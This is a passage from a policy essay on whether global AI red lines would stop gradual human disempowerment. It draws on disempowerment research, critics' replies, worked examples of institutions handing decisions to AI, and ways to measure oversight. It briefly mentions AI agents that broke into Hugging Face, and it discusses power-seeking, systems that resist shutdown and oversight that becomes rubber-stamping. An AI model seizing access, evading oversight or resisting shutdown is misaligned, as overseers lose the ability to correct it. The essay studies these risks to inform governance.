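Advocates' main reply to these obstacles is that willing states can begin without the others, which the campaign's organisers allowed for in their timetable. The Mine Ban Treaty is a good precedent. In 1996 the same weapons convention failed to ban landmines, again because it needed consensus. Canada invited the countries that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and they signed the treaty 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China.

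The precedent works less well for AI. A country that joins the landmine treaty destroys its own mines, which helps people whether or not Russia joins. The most capable AI models come mostly from the United States and China, so if the Norwegian and Finnish group promised not to build self-copying systems, it would be giving up something few of its members could do anyway.

The group's influence would have to come from withholding access to its markets or technology. Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market, which is close to what the Beijing scientists proposed in 2024. The group also includes the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, so Türk's appeal to the countries in the supply chain applies to the Dutch too. But the Dutch government would risk a serious quarrel with Washington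 if it withheld those machines to put pressure on American developers.

Schwab and colleagues discuss two arguments from sceptics who doubt that selling rights would be enough. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that no international instrument can bind an American government determined to control its own AI development, and that middle powers would do better to regulate how people deploy AI. The second argument is that companies can easily comply with AI rules differently in each country. A company can write detailed safety documents for European customers and minimal ones for everyone else, and sell both the same model.

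That second argument applies to rules about documents, but it is much weaker against a ban on a capability, because a model that can copy itself can do so wherever the customer lives. A company that wanted to sell in Europe would have to change the model, build a separate one or leave the market. Capability red lines would therefore give a coalition more influence over developers than most AI rules do, but they would also make developers more likely to leave.

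AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He has in mind cases like the July break-in. Enforcing existing laws would not require a new agreement between rivals, but prosecutors could act only after the event, and they would need the American government's cooperation, since most of the companies are based in the United States.

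A coalition that closed its markets would also have to do without the models it excluded. Germany might manage without them for a while, but it would be much harder for Kenya, whose president also signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement and whose hospitals and companies may have fewer alternatives.

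## Would these lines catch a gradual loss of human influence?

Almost none of the proposed red lines would stop a gradual loss of human influence. They forbid particular acts and abilities, but people could lose most of their influence through decisions that are lawful, approved and often sensible. For example, a country whose hospitals depend on a foreign AI model has lost some of its freedom to refuse that model, even though nobody has broken a rule. A few of the lines would still help, mainly by protecting some of the ways people could win influence back.

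### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states roughly serve people, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work to run, which gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering. It is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

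In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in a century. Most customers have money because somebody pays for their work, and they can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid too. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does people's influence as customers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder work, but AI could compete for that work as well.

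People could gradually lose influence without anyone wishing them harm. A company that insists on human checks may lose business to one that lets software decide. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but have few such costs for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, so employers need the machines even more.

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might do the same. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what any government can do to its own people.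 An automated force would remove that limit. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas used to survive only if people held them and passed them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now write and spread ideas, and may increasingly be their audience too. A movement that harmed people could then keep growing after its human followers had dwindled.

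### How the losses combine

People could try to use one institution to repair another. For instance, if wages collapse, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. If the state regulated AI-made culture, it would gain power over what citizens hear. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising to defend the practice.

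Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, which GDP figures would not show. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none seeks power. The loss could become effectively irreversible because it weakens the votes, strikes and protests that people would use to correct it.

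*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more precisely, as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation with no realistic way of restoring it. Formal authority could survive this, so a parliament might keep passing laws that it no longer shaped.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how fast institutions might lose the ability to take work back from AI. Its baseline is a loss of 8% of capacity a year, and it tests rates from 3% to 15%. At a constant 8%, an institution would lose half its capacity in a little over eight years, compared with about four years at 15% and about 23 years at 3%. The rates come from research on outsourcing and on skills that people lose when they rely on AI, not from observing governments, so they are only a rough guide.

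### Catastrophe by accumulation

Research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, usually focuses on sudden disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

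Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, AI has helped private laboratories make more dangerous pathogens, and both democracies and dictatorships practise mass surveillance. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but together they leave it too fragile to survive a shock.

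Red lines would do more against this danger than against gradual disempowerment. Several of Kasirzadeh's disruptions are acts by an identifiable party, such as a laboratory that makes a pathogen or a government that watches everyone. If governments enforced bans on those acts, there would be fewer disruptions, though the job losses would remain. Inspectors would have no one to investigate in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without any crime or final shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as something that no single agent or defining event causes.

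### What critics dispute

The economist Tyler Cowen called the disempowerment paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with many systems checking one another, and sees no reason for AIs in China and America to collude against people.

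Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't depend on AIs colluding. He argues that even if every person and company has an obedient AI, those who let theirs act without asking will do better than those who insist on approving each step, so the cautious must do the same or fall behind. He expects checks and balances among AIs to protect people about as well as those among people protect monkeys. This is a good answer to Cowen on collusion, but it assumes that the advantage of removing people from decisions is large and keeps growing.

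The researcher Tom Davidson makes a more detailed case in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Their AI systems can invest for them, and as customers they will still decide which cultural products succeed. For everyone to lose power, the leaders of the main AI companies and states would also have to let their own power slip away, even though honest AI advisers could warn them. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

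Ownership may protect people less than Davidson supposes. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so owners are secure only as long as the state has an interest in protecting them. People can also keep a formal position after losing the power that came with it. British governments still act in the King's name, though he has little of the power that earlier kings had. But English kings lost that power openly, through a civil war and a revolution, which supports Davidson's view that those at the top would resist.

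Davidson adds that people could respond to the problem as it emerges, with help from AI, and that handing decisions to competent, well-intentioned AI might be good. Matthew Barnett commented on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025) that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats gave way to other human beings, so the comparison is weaker if nobody's interests replace those of the people who lose out.

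*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including only the feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička writes that in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He points out that people do organise, and may do so early because they expect AI to threaten them. He borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door that people can decline to walk through. His criticism makes an unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

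The question about red lines remains even if Davidson is right, because in his version, too, most people would lose their influence through ordinary market decisions, without anyone breaking the law.

### The lines one by one

The table shows whether slow displacement would ever violate the lines in the Beijing statement and the *Global Call*. It also includes a ban on operating critical infrastructure without human oversight, which the campaign's explainers give as an example of a red line on AI use.

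| Red line | Would slow displacement violate it? | Who would be the violator? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without approval | No, as long as people keep approving | Nobody |
| Power seeking | Only if a system takes power that nobody gave it | The system |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack | No | Nobody |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | No, since nothing needs hiding | Nobody |
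| AI control of nuclear launch | Only if a state gives up the final decision | The state |
| Weapons that kill without human control | Yes, if they replace soldiers who could refuse | The state |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Yes, if a state uses them to prevent opposition | The state |
| Posing as a human | Rarely, since an AI companion can admit what it is | The provider |
| Harm to children | Sometimes, through hidden manipulation or missed monitoring | The provider |
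| Mass persuasion | Only if someone uses AI to manipulate people | The user |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | Perhaps, if society can no longer manage without them | Unclear |
| Critical infrastructure without human oversight | Yes, but not if the oversight is only a formality | The operator |

States are the violators in three rows, more than any other actor, and would probably break those lines late in the process. A government doesn't need to watch everyone until it has opponents to worry about. By then, people may already have lost much of their bargaining power as workers and taxpayers.

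States could also comply with some of the lines without achieving their purpose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. For instance, a president could keep the sole power to launch nuclear weapons while software supplied every warning, every estimate of the enemy's intentions and every option. The state would not have delegated the launch decision, but the president would be choosing among options that no person wrote.

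The shutdown line has a similar weakness. A ministry may be able to switch off its benefits software but be afraid to, because it no longer employs anyone who can do the software's work. An engineer would call that system terminable, even though the switch would be of little use to the ministry. The drafters would have to decide whether such a system counts as terminable, and the campaign's example doesn't settle the question.

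### Power that nobody took

On a quick reading, the red line on power seeking seems to fully cover a gradual loss of human influence. If AI systems ended up with most of the influence in society, the increase would certainly look undue.

But the line covers only what AI systems do, and a gradual loss of human influence comes mostly from people's decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access without permission, whereas a bank manager who buys software to assess loans gives it that role willingly.

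Advice is harder to classify. Suppose a ministry asks its AI system how to cut costs, and the system correctly answers that the cheapest option is to let it decide all claims below €1,000. The advice is honest and requested, but the system will gain influence if officials agree. The definition that the campaign's contributors suggest, an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals, might cover this if the claims were a large share of the ministry's work. It probably wouldn't cover a later increase in the limit to €1,200, or the one after that. A rule strict enough to catch each small step would also forbid a lot of useful advice.

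Drafters could instead place the duty on people and forbid them to hand over too much control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose such measures, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI ownership of assets. The closest item on the red-line lists is the ban on running critical infrastructure without human oversight, where it is at least clear that the operator would be the violator.

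Such a rule depends on meaningful oversight. Mowshowitz asks what good oversight does if the overseers cannot judge the decisions and know that they may lose their jobs for slowing things down. He also expects many people to agree to act as fronts for AI systems, signing whatever the software proposes. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think limits on AI influence will serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more money a limit costs, the harder people will try to get around it. A country that kept to strict limits while others did not might also fall behind, so people could end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies.

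Davidson's point about good delegation also applies here. Some handovers increase people's control over their lives, as when software finds a medical error that a tired doctor would have missed. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. Until someone answers it, a ban on delegation would prohibit both.

### A country where everyone complies

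In a hypothetical country, 1,000 firms and 20 ministries make a million consequential decisions a year about jobs, loans, contracts, permits and benefits. Each firm makes 800 and each ministry makes 10,000. At the start, people make 90% of the firms' decisions and 95% of the ministries'.

Each year, every firm hands AI 12% of the decisions that people still make there, and every ministry hands over 8%. After t years, people make 720,000 × 0.88^t decisions in firms and 190,000 × 0.92^t in ministries.

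| Decisions made by people | At the start | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In firms (of 800,000) | 720,000 | 432,000 | 259,000 |
| In ministries (of 200,000) | 190,000 | 136,000 | 98,000 |
| Share of all decisions | 91% | 57% | 36% |

People's share of decisions has fallen by about three-fifths in eight years. In that time no system has copied itself, broken into anything, helped with a weapon, posed as a person or lied to an inspector. A named manager approved each handover, and every system has an off switch. Each firm handed over about 86 decisions in the first year, which lowered the national share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so it would have seemed absurd for an inspector to ask any of them whether it was disempowering humanity.

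The share of decisions made by people could also fall without any organisation automating more of its own. Suppose that cautious organisations leave 90% of their decisions to people and make 900,000 of the million, while automated ones leave 20% to people and make the other 100,000. People then make 83% of all decisions. If the automated organisations are cheaper and grow until they make 700,000 of the decisions, people make only 41%. No organisation has changed how it works, but the cautious ones have lost business, which is what Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen to those that resist automation. A rule that forbade organisations to reduce their human share would therefore not stop the national share from falling.

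A real economy would also create new decisions for people to make, and some decisions matter far more than others. A country where people kept the 36% that included elections, wars and taxes would be much better off than one where they kept the 36% that covered minor matters such as office furniture. The example shows only that people can lose much of their influence even when everyone fully complies with the red lines.

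### What the lines would still protect

Advocates can answer that red lines do not have to prevent the loss of influence if they keep it reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. People can still restore it if they can meet in private, hear honest arguments, vote and protest, and if soldiers might refuse to fire on them. Bans on mass surveillance, mass persuasion and autonomous weapons each protect some of these conditions. The lines on nuclear command and shutdown let people keep the decision to start a nuclear war and the ability to switch a system off. A state that obeyed these lines would also find it much harder to predict and stop unrest before it began, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

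This is the best argument that the lines would protect against slow change, and some evidence supports it. In early 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. In this case, people defended two of the levers before governments had agreed on any ban.

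But the employees had influence partly because their companies needed them. A thousand signatures would matter much less to a company that could use AI to continue its research without the people who signed. Similarly, a general strike works because it stops services such as trains. Bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons would protect people's freedom to object, but would not restore any bargaining power they lost as workers. People would still have the vote, which doesn't depend on anyone needing their labour, and this may be the most valuable thing the lines protect.

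Advocates can also argue that banning the most capable systems would slow displacement. Mowshowitz thinks it would be far harder to stop people from using AI than to stop companies from developing it, because a limit on use has to reach every firm, agency and individual. On that view, limiting a handful of developers is more practical. Mowshowitz also mentions an estimate that "gradual" displacement might take only five to ten years, so even a delay of two or three years would give institutions much more time to adapt.

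The proposed lines would do little to slow a gradual loss of human influence because they don't limit general ability. A system that could run a company better than any human executive, but couldn't copy itself, attack a network or help with a weapon, would comply with nearly all of the lines. The line on self-improvement might hold back general ability if companies came to rely on AI to build AI. But it allows whatever people approve, and Anthropic's staff gave their approval as Claude came to lead more of the company's research.

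The child-safety example shows that a red line can cover slow harm. The organisers would require a child-rights impact assessment before a product's release, as well as monitoring for "cumulative" harms. Violators are easy to identify because a provider has either carried out the assessment or not. A government could impose a similar duty on any ministry that wanted to replace officials with AI. But a provider can study the children who use its product, whereas a ministry that studied its own handover would find a small and probably beneficial change. In the invented country, all 1,020 organisations could publish truthful assessments that reported no serious effect on human influence.

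*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by contributors to the campaign, describes red lines as "not a complete solution for all AI risks". It would be unfair to fault a ban on bioweapons for not protecting office jobs. But the Call warns of mass unemployment and the loss of meaningful human control, so people who sign it for those reasons may expect more from the red lines than the examples can deliver.

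### The heap and the self-torturer

No exact point separates healthy delegation from too much, so someone might conclude that a limit is impossible. This reasoning is a version of an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so repeating the step often enough seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. In the same way, handing over one more decision never seems to turn a society that people run into one that they don't.

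Lawmakers often face such problems. People don't suddenly mature at 18, but many countries let them vote from that birthday because the line has to go somewhere. Governments settled on the 2°C climate target in much the same way. A slightly arbitrary rule can still work as long as everyone uses the same one.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a harder case. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. Each increase seems worth taking, but eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

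Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though the next step will still look worthwhile when the time comes. This advice suits AI well, since each handover saves money, affects society too little to notice, and is hard to reverse once people lose the skills. It is also a good argument for drawing red lines early, as the campaign's research agenda recommends.

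But the self-torturer has one dial, and only he can turn it. In the invented country, 1,020 organisations each turn their own dial, and none controls the total. If one firm stops at a sensible point, the national share hardly changes, and the firm may lose its customers to competitors that carry on. The self-torturer gives up only the next $10,000 by stopping, while the firm could go out of business. So the firms need an agreement that binds them all, not just the self-control that would be enough for him.

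The self-torturer can also try out the settings and compare how they feel. A society may not be able to make a similar comparison because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, culture shapes what people want, and AI may increasingly produce that culture. A society that had delegated most of its decisions might therefore feel comfortable, and its citizens might sincerely vote to delegate more. Public alarm would then be an unreliable sign that the society had gone too far, so governments would need to choose the stopping point while people still remembered the alternative.

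The obstacle to a red line here is therefore aggregation rather than vagueness. The human share of decisions is an aggregate condition, like global temperature, so governments would have to turn any limit on it into duties that each firm and ministry could keep or break. With carbon, they can at least count every tonne equally. It is much less clear how to weigh a bank's refusal of a loan against a ministry's decision to close a school.

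## What would an agreed limit on gradual loss have to measure?

Nobody has a measure of human influence comparable to temperature for the climate. Statisticians have long records of labour's share of income, but that share can stay level while people lose their say in decisions. Other possible measures track influence more closely, but hardly anyone collects the data. Governments could still write workable rules for a particular ministry. Holding countries to a common limit would be harder, because groups in laboratory experiments mostly fail to avoid a danger when they don't know where it begins.

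Influence is hard to measure partly because no single person or body holds it. A company's board sets its goals, and an outsider can ask whether the company still follows them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no such authority and no explicit objectives, and defines control at that scale as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape people's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The number represents a judgement, so two people who agreed on every fact could choose different numbers because they cared about different kinds of influence.

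The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) finds no widely accepted metrics for this erosion. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed about a dozen metrics, and a public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects such figures.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the part of a country's output that people receive as pay for work. It reflects much of institutions' economic dependence on people, which gives institutions a reason to serve them. It also has the longest record of any candidate measure. Because the share has been so stable in the United States, a marked fall would stand out, much as recent warming does in the temperature record.

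But people can lose their say while labour's share stays the same. If a firm replaces ten clerks on €40,000 a year with software and hires one executive on €400,000, the share doesn't change, but one person now decides what ten used to decide. Companies could also change the figure through bookkeeping, since an owner who takes dividends instead of a salary lowers labour's share while doing the same work. A government that had promised to keep the share above some level could meet that promise by paying people for jobs that carry no responsibility. Kulveit and colleagues would measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, but national accounts have no such category.

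A related indicator is the share of public revenue that comes from people's work. Finance ministries already publish most of the data. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison with oil states, though it exaggerates when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But the paper's remedy would worsen this indicator, because a successful AI tax would raise the share of revenue that doesn't depend on citizens.

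### Decisions that people make or check

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Few organisations publish anything like this, though Anthropic has attempted something similar for its own work with an index of the research that Claude leads.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that adoption figures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may be able to do more than before. It suggests looking for "rubber-stamping" instead, by sending the people who approve AI decisions some examples they ought to flag.

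A hypothetical ministry decides 100,000 welfare claims a year. Officials decide 20,000 themselves and sign decisions proposed by software for the other 80,000. Testers plant 200 wrong proposals among the 80,000, and the officials catch 60 of them, or 30%. If every signature counts as review, people decided or reviewed all 100,000 claims. If only effective review counts, the figure is 20,000 plus 30% of 80,000, or 44,000 claims (44%).

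Testers would have to keep inventing new errors, because officials would learn to recognise the old ones. A commenter on the post adds that oversight can fail for institutional reasons. An official may notice a mistake and do nothing for fear of liability, or the office may respond slowly to a correct warning. Testers would miss both problems unless they also tracked what happened after an official noticed a planted error.

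The ministry also decides what counts as a decision, so it could get a good score by having people handle 50,000 changes of address while software decides who loses a disability payment. Even a fair count measures only whether a person made the decision, not whether citizens had any influence over that person. In the dictatorships of the 1950s, officials made every decision without software, yet most citizens had no say in them.

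### The ability to take work back

People become permanently disempowered only if they cannot restore their influence, so a limit could measure whether an organisation is able to take work back from AI. A ministry could test this by switching its software off for a week and having staff decide claims by hand. If 400 claims arrive each working day and the staff can decide 100, the ministry retains a quarter of its capacity, and its backlog would grow by about 6,000 claims in a month without the software. The drill would also show whether the ministry could realistically use its off switch.

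The ministry could cheat by running the drill in a quiet week or by keeping one small team trained for it. Cheating would be harder if an inspector chose the date and the office. Drills also make real claimants wait for their money, so ministries would want to run them rarely and on a small scale. Still, an annual drill would produce a record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years, might detect disempowerment before the worst effects occur.

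A drill would not detect political dependence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a future in which elections still take place but representatives ratify whatever the algorithms recommend. Every ministry in such a country might pass its drill even though nobody in parliament would ask to take the decisions back.

### Dependence on AI for judgement

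The most detailed data so far concern individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead them about what grows there, push them to rank jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

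Transcripts rarely show what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

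The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people would regret a message only after leaving the conversation.

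About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was under 1%.

A limit would have to measure the trend as well as the level, and the evidence on the trend is weaker. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People may have come to depend more on Claude, users may have grown more willing to reveal their troubles, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

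Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than conversations overall. Companies train their models on such ratings, so they have little commercial reason to reduce this kind of dependence, and user satisfaction is not evidence that it is harmless.

The method has several weaknesses as the basis for a legal limit. Anthropic used its own models to rate its own product. More than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human rater's, but on a four-step scale one step can decide whether a conversation counts as severe. A company under pressure could therefore lower its figure by adjusting the instructions to the rating model. The researchers published their instructions, so a regulator could apply the same test to every company if the companies opened their records.

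The study also treats each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asks for a little advice fifty times a week. Dependence is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if they rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars, because losing that skill does not affect their judgement or values.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a stricter definition, D = V(alone) − E[V(now)], where V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without the adviser and E[V(now)] is what they can expect to achieve given how they behave with the adviser. If someone would have reached 70 points alone and can now expect 60, D is 10. Both terms use the goals the person had at the start, so an adviser cannot lower D by changing what the person wants. D is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same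 person would have fared alone. Researchers could only estimate that by comparing similar people with and without an adviser.

### Choosing a starting point

A baseline for human influence would be more controversial than the "pre-industrial" baseline for warming. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a critique of the disempowerment argument, objects that proposals of this kind depend on an accurate measure of how well institutions serve people now. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point, and they leave open where the tipping points lie.

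If governments chose 2020 as the baseline, they would be treating that year's distribution of influence as the standard to preserve, even for people who had very little influence. A baseline is useful for detecting change, but it cannot show that the original level was good.

### Floors, triggers and reserved decisions

Lawmakers could use an indicator as a floor that the ministry must not go below, or as a trigger that obliges someone to act when the indicator moves. They could also skip the indicator and name the decisions that people must make.

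Suppose the law sets a floor, requiring people to make or effectively review at least 60% of welfare decisions. The hypothetical ministry, at 44%, would be in breach. It could comply by training its reviewers until they catch half of the errors instead of 30%, or by taking back about 23,000 claims from the software. Either would give people more real influence. But it could also raise its score with little extra work by giving staff the simple renewals and leaving the difficult refusals to software alone.

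A floor has no effect until the ministry reaches it, and someone has to justify choosing 60% over 50% or 70%. But a floor suits a ministry better than a firm, because welfare claimants can't switch to a cheaper competitor. The pressure on the ministry comes from its budget, which the same government controls.

A **trigger** starts a review when the indicator falls by a set amount, and lawmakers can choose that amount without knowing which level is dangerous. But a trigger based on the fall in a single year can miss a gradual loss. Suppose people in a ministry make 95% of its decisions, and each year it hands over 4% of those they still make. Their share falls by 3.8 points in the first year and by less in every later year. A trigger set at a fall of five points in one year would never start a review, although after eight years people would make only about 69% of the decisions. A trigger set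 at ten points below the original level would start one in the third year.

The ministry might pass its review because no single handover did obvious harm. If each approval reset the baseline, the ministry could lose ten points, pass, and lose ten more. The law would work better if it kept the original baseline and halted further handovers until an outside body, such as a parliamentary committee, voted to allow them.

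**Reserved decisions.** The law could instead require a person to make any decision to stop a family's main income or to accuse a claimant of fraud. This is the closest of the three to a red line, because an inspector can tell from a single file who made the decision. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

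The word "solely" is weak because a person who signs whatever the software proposes may satisfy it. The software can also influence decisions earlier, by choosing which cases officials see. If it selects 5,000 suspicious claims out of 100,000, officials may carefully decide every case they receive and never see the other 95,000. A reserved decision therefore needs the same planted errors as a floor does, and a random sample of the cases the software did not select.

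Reserving some decisions for officials would leave most of the ministry's work open to automation, but the rule might last for that reason. Having officials decide a few thousand grave cases costs little, so the ministry would gain little by evading the rule. A trigger could cover gradual change in the rest of the ministry's work.

### The threshold experiments

All three rules bind one ministry in one country. A country that adopts them pays for the extra staff, while other countries may not adopt them at all, so an international limit depends on whether fear of a shared danger is enough to make countries cooperate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested this in the laboratory.

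Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1 for a common fund. Everyone in the group received €0.05 for each chip any member bought. If the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a non-binding target for the group and made non-binding pledges. The instructions did not mention climate change.

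When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the groups bought an average of 77 chips. Across the two versions with an uncertain threshold, disaster was certain for 16 of the 20 groups, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

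The students' incentives explain the difference. With a threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6, and a student who fails to pay it causes a loss of €15. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip bought within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that everyone gets. An expensive chip therefore returns €0.20 to the student who pays €1 for it, but €2 to the group.

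If the uncertain range is R chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This is more than €1 only when R is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 100 students for each of five ranges.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
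|---|---|---|
| 150, known exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the 140 to 160 version, every group suffered the disaster. The results for the narrowest and widest versions match those of 2012 exactly, so the researchers probably reused those groups, and the new evidence comes from the three versions in between.

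Better information about a threshold can arrive late, as it might with AI. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds towards an unknown threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The wider warning made little difference, but the narrower one raised average contributions from about $101 to $124. If the threshold had been $120, 70% of the groups with the narrow warning would have reached it, compared with 30% of those with no warning. There were only ten groups in each version, so this difference could be chance.

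### A danger point nobody can locate

These results are discouraging for a limit on gradual disempowerment. Groups in the 2014 experiment failed when the threshold could fall anywhere between 140 and 160 chips. Nobody knows whether people lose control of their institutions when their share of decisions falls to 80% or to 20%, or whether any such point exists.

More encouragingly, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, which suggests that governments would not have to agree on exactly how bad disempowerment would be. But the loss the students faced was always at least €10, so the experiment did not test the position of a government that expects no loss, or expects to gain from AI while others lose influence.

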